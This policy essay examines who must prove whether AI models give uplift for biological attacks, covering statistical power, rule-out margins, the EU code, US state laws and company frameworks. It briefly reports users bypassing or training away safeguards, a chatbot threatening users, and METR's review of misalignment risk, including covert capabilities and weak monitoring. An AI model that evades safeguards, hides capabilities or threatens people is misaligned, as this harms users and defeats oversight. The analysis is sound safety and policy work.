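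Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would also start with transparency laws and use what they reveal to write binding rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is too slow on Amodei's own timeline, which puts powerful AI one or two years away. The laboratory uplift trial took more than a year, so if lawmakers wait for transparency reports before requiring trials, the first results may come after the models that worried them have been replaced.

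### Marginal risk

Critics of putting the burden on developers want to know how much a model adds to dangers that already exist. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, and define it for open models as the extra risk to society compared with older technology, closed models or another reference point. A model that gives accurate information about pandemic viruses adds little risk if the same information is easy to find online.

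Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the risk from open models has six steps. Analysts identify the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. They look for evidence of marginal risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They said an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it is not enough to show that open models increase the risk.

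The comparison is the right one, and uplift studies make it, but it doesn't determine who has to supply the evidence. A regulator could require critics to show that marginal risk is above zero, or require developers to show that it is below a margin.

Kapoor and colleagues would consider further measures once researchers have reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk. This standard puts the burden of persuasion on people who want restrictions. It also makes small studies look more reassuring than they are. A footnote in their paper cites the 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies as finding that language models do not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, but both studies were too small to detect a moderate effect reliably.

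The choice of reference point can decide the result. Suppose that 5% of people succeed with the internet, 8% with a model on its developer's servers, and 15% with the same model's open weights. Releasing the weights triples the success rate compared with the internet, but less than doubles it compared with the hosted version. If a release is acceptable only when it less than doubles the success rate, this one is unacceptable compared with the internet but acceptable compared with the hosted version. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since its safeguards can fail.

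People who ask for evidence first differ in how much they ask for. Bommasani and colleagues reserved a "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy". They also called for rigorous testing before release, and by 2025 the same researchers wanted governments to encourage such testing and protect outsiders who carry it out. Their position is compatible with a duty to run studies. The investor Martin Casado, quoted by Casper and colleagues, would keep to existing regulation until the marginal risks of AI are understood. If existing regulation requires no one to run an adequate study, that condition may never be met, as the EPA found with chemicals.

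Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on controlling individual models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want society's resilience to become central to managing the risks. If they are right, withholding one model improves safety less, and the money for a large trial might do more good if spent on screening orders of synthetic DNA. But the people building those defences need to know how much uplift to prepare for. Kapoor et al. also acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, so a restriction could be worthwhile even if similar models arrive a year later.

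### Can a developer prove a negative?

A common objection to putting the burden on developers is that nobody can prove a model safe. In 2023, critics argued that nobody knew what such a proof would look like, and that literally requiring one would therefore ban AI development. They feared that a looser requirement would produce thousands of pages of documents that only large companies could afford to write, or proofs of narrow claims that had little to do with safety.

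A rule-out test with a stated margin addresses much of this. The developer has to show that uplift on a specific task is below that margin, and it can calculate in advance how many people it needs. With 680 people per arm, a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing at a margin of 2.

Some real proposals were less definite. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that a California bill, later known as SB 1047, would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". That wording alone does not specify how much uplift a developer must exclude. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a later version of the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

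The objection also applies to part of *Affirmative safety*. Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators could require evidence that developers understand how their systems work internally. They concede that, as of 2024, research on model internals had produced nothing that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Requiring such evidence before release would therefore have been close to a ban on releasing these systems.

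*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* examines when a regulator can design a scheme that compliant providers will join and non-compliant ones will avoid. It proves that this is possible only if the non-compliant patterns of results form a "credal" set, roughly one in which a mixture of any two patterns is also non-compliant. A single margin meets this condition because, for example, if two models each at least double the success rate, so does any mixture of their results.

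If a rule fails any model that doubles success on *either* of two tasks, a mixture of two failing models can still pass. For example, one model might double success only on the first task and another only on the second, with the same unaided success rate for both models. An equal mixture of their results shows a 1.5-fold rise on each task, which would pass. Regulators who want to exclude a list of dangers therefore face trade-offs that a single margin avoids.

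Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise a more serious difficulty in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. An evaluation can show that a model can do at least a certain amount, but not that it can't do more. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A confidence interval accounts for chance in who took part in a study, but not for the possibility that somebody later finds a better way to use the model.

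Barnett and Thiergart nevertheless think evaluators could in principle assess misuse, if they could get more out of a model than attackers can. Evaluators may be able to use versions without safety training, or train a model further on dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a condition in which the model works alone. If it does better alone than people do with its help, the participants are probably using it badly, and the study understates what a more skilful user could do.

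A developer can therefore rule out only uplift above a margin, for people of a given skill who use the methods known at the time. This claim is narrower than "the model is safe", but evidence can support it.

### Can outsiders show harm without access?

If outsiders have to show uplift, they need to test the model an attacker might end up with. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 5% to 10% without its safeguards and to 6% with them. With 470 people per arm, researchers would have a 90% chance of detecting uplift if they could test the model without safeguards, but about a 17% chance if they could use only the public version. Testing the public version would be a fair test of that product, but they would learn little about what could happen if someone stole the weights or found a way round the safeguards. Many developers' terms of service also forbid users to bypass safeguards, even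 for research.

Outsiders also depend on developers for information. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them.

Still, outsiders can show uplift. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked outside the leading developers, found more than threefold uplift on computer-based biology tasks. But the laboratory trial used leading models without their usual classifiers, which outsiders can hardly arrange unless developers cooperate.

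Outsiders get access to an open-weight model on the day of its release, but by then their findings can no longer affect the decision to release it. A regulator could solve this by giving independent researchers early access, and the developer would then not need to run the study itself. Somebody would still have to pay for the study, and the regulator would still need a default for inconclusive results.

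### What should happen when a developer cannot rule out uplift?

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. If the justification is inadequate, regulators could stop further development and some releases. Barnett and Thiergart also say that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict version of the rule might stop a lot of work at once.

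Blocking every model that fails a rule-out test would be severe because harmless models can fail too, and in small studies they usually do. Adding safeguards is often a less drastic way to deal with the uncertainty.

To compare the options, suppose that safeguards cost $20 million, that withholding the model costs $1 billion in lost benefits, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes $20 billion of harm. Suppose also that safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from a hosted model but only 10% from an open-weight model, because attackers can remove the safeguards. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

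| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release without safeguards | Hosted, with safeguards | Open weights, with safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 120 | 920 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 220 | 1,820 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 1,020 | 9,020 | 1,000 |

For the hosted model, safeguards have the lowest expected loss until the chance of danger reaches about 49%. For the open-weight model, withholding becomes the better choice at a little over 5%. The two columns differ because safeguards work better on the hosted model. The same inconclusive study could therefore justify releasing a model with safeguards on the developer's servers while keeping its weights private. All these figures are invented, and a much larger possible loss would favour withholding in both cases.

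The claim that safeguards work has to be tested too. A developer could run a further trial with the safeguards switched on, or pay skilled people to try to get round them. Otherwise, the regulator would be accepting an unproven claim about safeguards in place of one about uplift.

Developers can also withdraw a hosted model. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled both for every customer within hours. The ability to withdraw a hosted model makes it more reasonable to release one while a larger study continues, but withdrawal helps only if someone discovers the danger before an attacker exploits it. It is also a blunt remedy, since customers whom the order did not cover lost access too.

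### Small developers and open weights

A large trial may cost more than training the model it tests. Kapoor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing time to train Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million, roughly a third as much as the $17 million trial. A rule that makes every developer rule out a doubling would leave only large companies in the field, even if most small developers' models were harmless.

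Regulators could exempt models trained with little computing power. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for duties like registration, where a company included by mistake only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. The defence is weaker when the duty costs millions. A threshold can also miss dangerous models, because a small developer could train an existing open model further on virology at modest expense.

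Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction exceeds a set level. They would fit an equation of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where *U* is the uplift, each *BM* is a benchmark score and each β measures how much that benchmark contributes to the prediction. This would spare many small developers the cost of a trial. At present, though, there is very little to fit it to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, which cover different tasks, and several give no uplift ratio at all. An equation based on such small studies would inherit their errors. It would become more useful if large developers had to run adequate trials and share the results, so that smaller companies could rely on them.

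Kapoor and colleagues object to rules that make open-weight developers responsible for what other people do with their models, because these developers can do little to monitor or prevent misuse once the weights are public. This is a strong objection to liability for every later use, but it does not apply to a study that the developer completes before release. That study does have to cover what users could turn the model into. Testing an open model with its refusals intact would be misleading, because users can train them away.

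The benefits of openness also make the decision harder than it appears in the table. Open weights let researchers repeat experiments on a model that its developer can't later retire, and let more people decide how a model should behave. Hosting the model instead would preserve some of its usefulness but lose much of these benefits. But a developer can't undo an open release if later evidence shows it was a mistake, as it could with a hosted one. That justifies asking for a stronger study before an open release than before a hosted one, unless an equally capable model is already available to download.

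### What more participants cannot fix

Even a large uplift study measures performance on a proxy for an attack. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart explain that a null result is reassuring only if evaluators have considered all the relevant ways of causing harm and brought out the model's full abilities. Success at the proxy must also be *necessary* for success at the real task. An attacker who could get a virus without rebuilding it from its genetic sequence would not need the skills that the laboratory trial tested, so the trial's upper bound on uplift would not apply to that attacker.

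The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* shows how much measured uplift can depend on the task and the scoring. Ten volunteers tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, as did one of the five without it. Those who failed got some expert guidance and tried again, after which the totals were four with AI and three without. The ratio of successes fell from 3 to 1.3, though with so few people neither figure is reliable.

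The pilot's researchers concluded that their task was too easy for the control group. In a rule-out test, an easy task can make the result meaningless. If 60% of people succeed without the model, the success rate with it cannot be more than 1.7 times as high, because it cannot exceed 100%. Every model would be below a margin of 2, however dangerous it was. The researchers recommend adding obstacles such as time limits, missing reagents or mislabelled samples. These would leave more room for uplift to appear, but using them assumes that a real attacker would face similar obstacles.

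Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxies by measuring how similar they are to the tasks of concern. In their example, experts rate each task on 18 characteristics, such as complexity and the biology knowledge it requires. Researchers then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. The appendix suggests a minimum correlation of 0.25, at which the proxy would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other task. The main text gives a stricter example, in which the proxy would explain 25%, but that still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Researchers also can't check proxies against a real attack.

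A calculation shows how this limits the value of a larger sample. Suppose 5% of people succeed at the proxy with or without the model, so the estimated ratio is 1. Suppose also that uplift on the real task typically differs from uplift on the proxy by a factor of 1.5 in either direction (a standard deviation of ln 1.5 on the logarithmic scale). The upper limits below use a one-sided error rate of 5%.

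| People per arm | Upper limit for uplift on the proxy | Upper limit for uplift on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 680 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Increasing each arm from 75 to 680 people lets us conclude much more about the real task, but going on to 5,000 adds little, and the extra money would be better spent on a second, different proxy. The factor of 1.5 is a guess, and if it were 2, even an unlimited sample could not exclude a threefold rise.

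Because of this uncertainty, a developer can easily dismiss a finding of uplift on the grounds that the task was artificial, and a critic can dismiss a null result for the same reason. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to have outside experts review a developer's assumptions would help, even without their rule for halting development. If the review took place before the trial, the developer and its critics would have to say whether they accepted the proxy before either knew which side the result would favour.

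## What do current laws and company policies require?

No developer has to agree on a proxy, a margin or a sample size with anyone before it releases a model. The main laws and company policies make developers responsible for testing but let them decide how much uplift is acceptable, and none sets a minimum statistical power. The EU's code of practice comes closest to making a developer rule out a risk before release.

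| | Who must test | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | Who sets the margin | Sample size or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer, but it judges its own case | Developer | Mentioned only as examples of good practice |
| California and New York laws | Developer, as far as its own framework provides | Mostly the public, because release can go ahead | Developer | No minimum |
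| Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic, which had to add safeguards | Anthropic | No minimum |
| Anthropic's policy in July 2026 | Anthropic | Depends on the company's executives | Anthropic | No minimum |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks | The company | Depends on the company's executives | The company | No minimum |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts the burden of producing evidence on developers. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce the risks. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply. Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

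The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by expert groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, says in an opening recital that developers will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless the risk can be "conclusively ruled out" with a less advanced one. A developer with a weak model might therefore be able to rule out the risk with a simple set of questions. The recital does not make conclusive proof a condition of release. No test could literally meet such a condition, because every rule-out test has an error rate.

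Another recital endorses the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data. The only step it recommends on that basis is that developers consider trends in research and adoption when they list the risks a model might pose. This could lengthen the list, but it does not determine who bears the burden when a study of one of those risks is inconclusive.

A developer may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, so the developer formally bears the burden of persuasion. If it can't make that determination, it must first take steps such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

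However, the developer also sets the standard it has to meet. It defines tiers of risk by what a model can do and explains why a model below a given tier is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, the code describes the risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or significantly increasing the impact of an attack, but doesn't define "significantly". A developer could set the threshold at a fivefold rise in success, which takes about 130 people per arm to rule out in the running example, or at a doubling (about 680) or a 30% rise (about 4,700).

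The code also requires a "safety margin", a buffer for whatever might make the assessment too optimistic, such as weak elicitation, later improvements to the model or users bypassing its safeguards. This is different from the margin in a rule-out test. The code's examples don't include sampling error, but it would fit naturally. The Commission could expect a developer to compare the upper confidence limit, instead of the best estimate, with its chosen tier. For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, that would mean using a ratio of 2.6 instead of 0.79.

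### Does the code require statistical power?

The code mentions statistical power once, in its glossary. Evaluations must have "internal validity", meaning that their results are as accurate as scientifically possible and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. The glossary lists examples of how a developer may show this, including "large enough sample sizes" and "measuring statistical significance and statistical power", but a developer can point to other evidence instead. A developer can also measure power without having enough of it. For example, one that tests 75 people per arm and reports a 31% chance of detecting a doubling has measured its power correctly.

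A regulator could still make a good argument from the general standard. If a developer relies on a study's null result to call a risk acceptable, but the study would miss a doubling two times in three, then the study has a methodological flaw that undermines the developer's conclusion. It is unclear whether the Commission and the courts would accept this argument.

The code doesn't require developers to run uplift studies. It lists them as one possible method alongside benchmarks, simulations and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also allows developers to express the resulting risk in words such as "moderate", so a developer could comply without putting a number on uplift.

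Some of the other requirements would improve an uplift study if a developer ran one. Evaluators have to get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, which would rule out a study in which participants barely used it. They should also have access to a version with few or no safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, from design to analysis. That is half of the eight weeks participants spent in the laboratory trial, so a developer planning around this figure would need a much quicker test.

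Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A developer can skip this step if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. The code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

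Once a new model has completed the full assessment and the EU's AI Office has received its report, that model can become the reference for the next one. A series of small increases could therefore add up to a large one without any outside evaluation. A fixed reference model would prevent this.

### What the Commission can do

Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release. They must give the AI Office a report by the day the model goes on the market. They can take up to 15 more business days if they have sent a shorter interim report and the office thinks they are acting in good faith. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include all evaluation results relevant to the risk. This resembles the EU's chemicals law, under which companies could sell substances before anyone had read their files closely.

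The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, although developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, far more than any uplift study would cost. But to impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The burden of persuasion therefore shifts to the Commission after release, and vague terms like "appropriate" and "acceptable" will make that burden harder to meet.

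After a model goes on sale, the code still requires developers to update the report if they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models unless little has changed. If a large trial ended after release and found uplift, the developer would have to reconsider its justification. But the code does not require the developer to start such a trial, whereas the American drug regulator can require companies to run trials of drugs already on sale.

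The code also gives outsiders better access. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. An outside group that could pay for the study could therefore test what a model can do with minimal safeguards.

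### State laws that enforce developers' own promises

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it covers expert-level help with biological weapons. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it tests for them. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

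SB 53 leaves the developer to translate a figure of 50 deaths into a margin for an uplift study. If the study is inconclusive, the law does not prevent release. The state's attorney general can act if the developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but the state then has to prove its case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half the cost of the laboratory trial.

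Enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to trials with 90% power to rule out a doubling could face a penalty if it later runs a smaller one, while a developer that promises only to "conduct appropriate evaluations" faces much less risk of a penalty.

Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements, separate from its older voluntary policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the framework as weaker than the voluntary policy and said it had no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable to want when testing methods change every few months. But if the framework that a state can enforce requires less than the voluntary policy, the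 law adds little to what the company would have done anyway.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it, including the ban, with rules modelled on California's. The law is due to take effect in January 2027. Even the original ban would have left the state to show that a risk was unreasonable, much as the main American chemicals law did for decades. Neither New York's law nor California's requires a minimum sample size or statistical power.

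### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The federal government has relied mainly on agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

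The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting in early December. They are to hire external auditors and draft roadmaps for biosecurity and cybersecurity by the end of 2026, and their board committees are to meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the original accord had no firm deadlines and did not make clear what would happen to a company that ignored it. An auditor could check whether a company ran the studies it had promised, but would need a margin to judge whether those studies were large enough. A biosecurity roadmap would be a sensible place to set that margin.

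Congress could still override the state laws. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have overridden significant parts of them. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin objected that the bill also seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model. If he is right, the government would have carried a heavy burden of persuasion. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and pointed out that it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California eventually passed. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others.

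### Why Anthropic added safeguards in 2025

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 had a clearer rule for inconclusive evidence than either state law has now. It required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a danger threshold. According to Anthropic's report on the decision, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

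Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger safeguards, but it could not reach the same judgement about Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out" the risks in question was "not possible". TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said its modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic also stated that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

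Anthropic also wanted the safeguards to be ready before they became necessary, and expected to improve them through use, so it might have added them even after a somewhat more reassuring study. The decision is still a good example of how a restriction default can work, because an inconclusive result led to a specific, limited and reversible measure. Anthropic released Opus 4 with classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content.

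The default was also affordable. In early 2026, the company said the safeguards' cost to its operations was reasonable, although Amodei later listed them among measures that had been very costly commercially. A company will find it easier to rule against itself if it then has to add a classifier than if it has to withhold a model.

Anthropic also decided that Opus 4 did not need its next, stricter level of safeguards. The same evidence was therefore enough to rule out the higher level of danger but not the lower one. One would expect this from a wide confidence interval, but the company stated no margin for either judgement.

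### The "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that thresholds set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

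Part of the ambiguity comes from sample size. In the running example, where the margin is a doubling, a study is inconclusive if it neither finds significant uplift nor rules out a doubling. The table gives the approximate chance of an inconclusive result.

| People per arm | Model gives no uplift | Model doubles success |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 70% | 64% |
| 150 | 56% | 45% |
| 300 | 33% | 20% |
| 680 | 5% | Under 1% |

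A study with 75 people per arm will probably end in the zone of ambiguity whether or not the model is dangerous, while a study with 680 per arm almost never will. Developers and their funders could therefore shrink this part of the zone by spending more.

Adding participants would not fix the delay, and could make it worse if the larger trial took longer to run. If a trial finds that last year's model doubled people's success, the finding is still useful, because this year's models probably help at least as much. But if the trial rules out a doubling, it does so only for last year's model. Slow trials are therefore better suited to showing danger than to ruling it out, which is a problem when a rule requires developers to rule it out.

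Anthropic required safeguards for its own models even when the evidence was inconclusive. But it found that this uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act, and the evidence did little to change their default of carrying on as before.

### From an "affirmative case" to a "strong argument"

Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times, and the changes show how hard it is to fix a standard of proof in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company replaced evaluations specified beforehand with a duty to make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This put the burden of persuasion on the company, but the company also dropped a 6× buffer, one of the few numbers in the policy, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine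 how large the buffer should be.

The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer "make a strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Ideally, third parties would decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic suggests national regulation for this, with independent auditors or standards bodies as a voluntary substitute until then.

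This is a rule-out standard in form, and a sensible one, since the developer makes the argument and a third party judges it. But the policy does not quantify "significantly". If the word meant *statistically* significantly, a developer could base its argument on a small trial that found no significant difference. It presumably means "substantially", in which case the argument needs a margin, and the third party would have to choose one or accept the developer's.

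Whether Anthropic commits to following the recommendation depends on what its competitors do. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to requiring a strong argument for safety and to delaying development if necessary. That commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match competitors' overall reduction of risk if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety.

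The policy is firmer on the dangers that led to the 2025 decision. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the existing safeguards, so a similar model should still have them even if an uplift study is inconclusive. The weaker commitment matters more for future models that might need safeguards the company cannot provide alone. Calvin criticised the 2026 version for dropping commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company could not give enough assurance about the risks, and the policy's text gives his criticism some support.

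The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. Outside review is compulsory only if the company concludes that a model could automate AI research and has also removed important information from the public version of its risk report. A model that raised serious doubts only about biological risks would not trigger this requirement, although the trust can ask for a review at any time. An annual outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

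### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological capability if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so its commitment, like Anthropic's, depends partly on what others do.

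In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. It added safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. OpenAI's framework did not require it to treat inconclusive evidence this way, whereas Anthropic's policy at the time did.

The 2021 baseline is useful for uplift studies because comparing every model with the same old tools prevents developers from excusing each small increase by pointing to the previous model. Anthropic similarly suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023 for its threshold for new kinds of weapons. Researchers can roughly recreate the 2021 baseline by blocking AI tools in the control arm, as the laboratory trial did, but recreating the 2023 baseline would require access to models that their developers may have retired.

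Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them, so that its tests should give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. An alert threshold shifts some of the risk of error to the developer, because the developer has to respond before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The protection this gives depends on the gap between the alert threshold and the critical capability level, and on whether the tests are sensitive enough to detect a model that falls between them.

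All three companies use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "substantial" where a rule-out test would need a number. The frameworks have also led to few human studies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but for none of the other six developers it compared, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The count leaves out at least one earlier study, which OpenAI ran on GPT-4 the year before. But it suggests that developers who must assess risk, but can choose how, seldom run the most informative and expensive kind of test.

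### An outsider's judgement of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, review part of its August 2026 risk report. That part concerned misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. The review did not address how much Claude helps people make weapons, but it is an example of someone other than the developer deciding whether a risk has been ruled out.

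Judging by its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on a chain of qualitative claims. For example, it says that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that it is "somewhat unlikely" that their training produced a hidden and pervasive problem. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

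Low statistical power raises that last doubt about a null result. By METR's verdict, Anthropic therefore met its burden if it had to show that the risk was probably low, but not if it had to rule the risk out. The company's policy attaches no consequence to either verdict, so the review could inform the decision but not change the default.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

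METR had much more access for a second assessment, of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold meant to serve as an early warning. This time, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about the risk and describe what was missing, but other researchers could not check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

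## Could the cost and control of studies be shared?

Developers could pay for uplift studies that somebody else designs and runs. An industry fund, a levy, a government institute and an independent trial centre could each do part of this. Comparing several models with the same control group would also lower the cost. Control is harder to share than cost, because whoever runs the study may still depend on developers for funding or access.

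### An industry fund

The leading developers already share a research fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes a fund of more than $10 million, set up in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which the same four companies founded, took over.

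The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that received a total of more than $5 million in December 2025. At least two of them, a human uplift study by Nemesys Insights and a cybersecurity study at Morgan State University, compare people working with and without AI. The average grant was roughly half a million dollars, about a quarter of what the laboratory trial cost. A trial with 680 people per arm would have cost $17 million and used up the whole fund.

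The fund also decides which questions to pay for. It invited proposals on particular topics and plans to spend its remaining money on narrowly scoped projects. Nemesys also worked with Amazon on its study of 527 people. In such a small field, an evaluator that annoys one developer may lose both a client and a source of grants.

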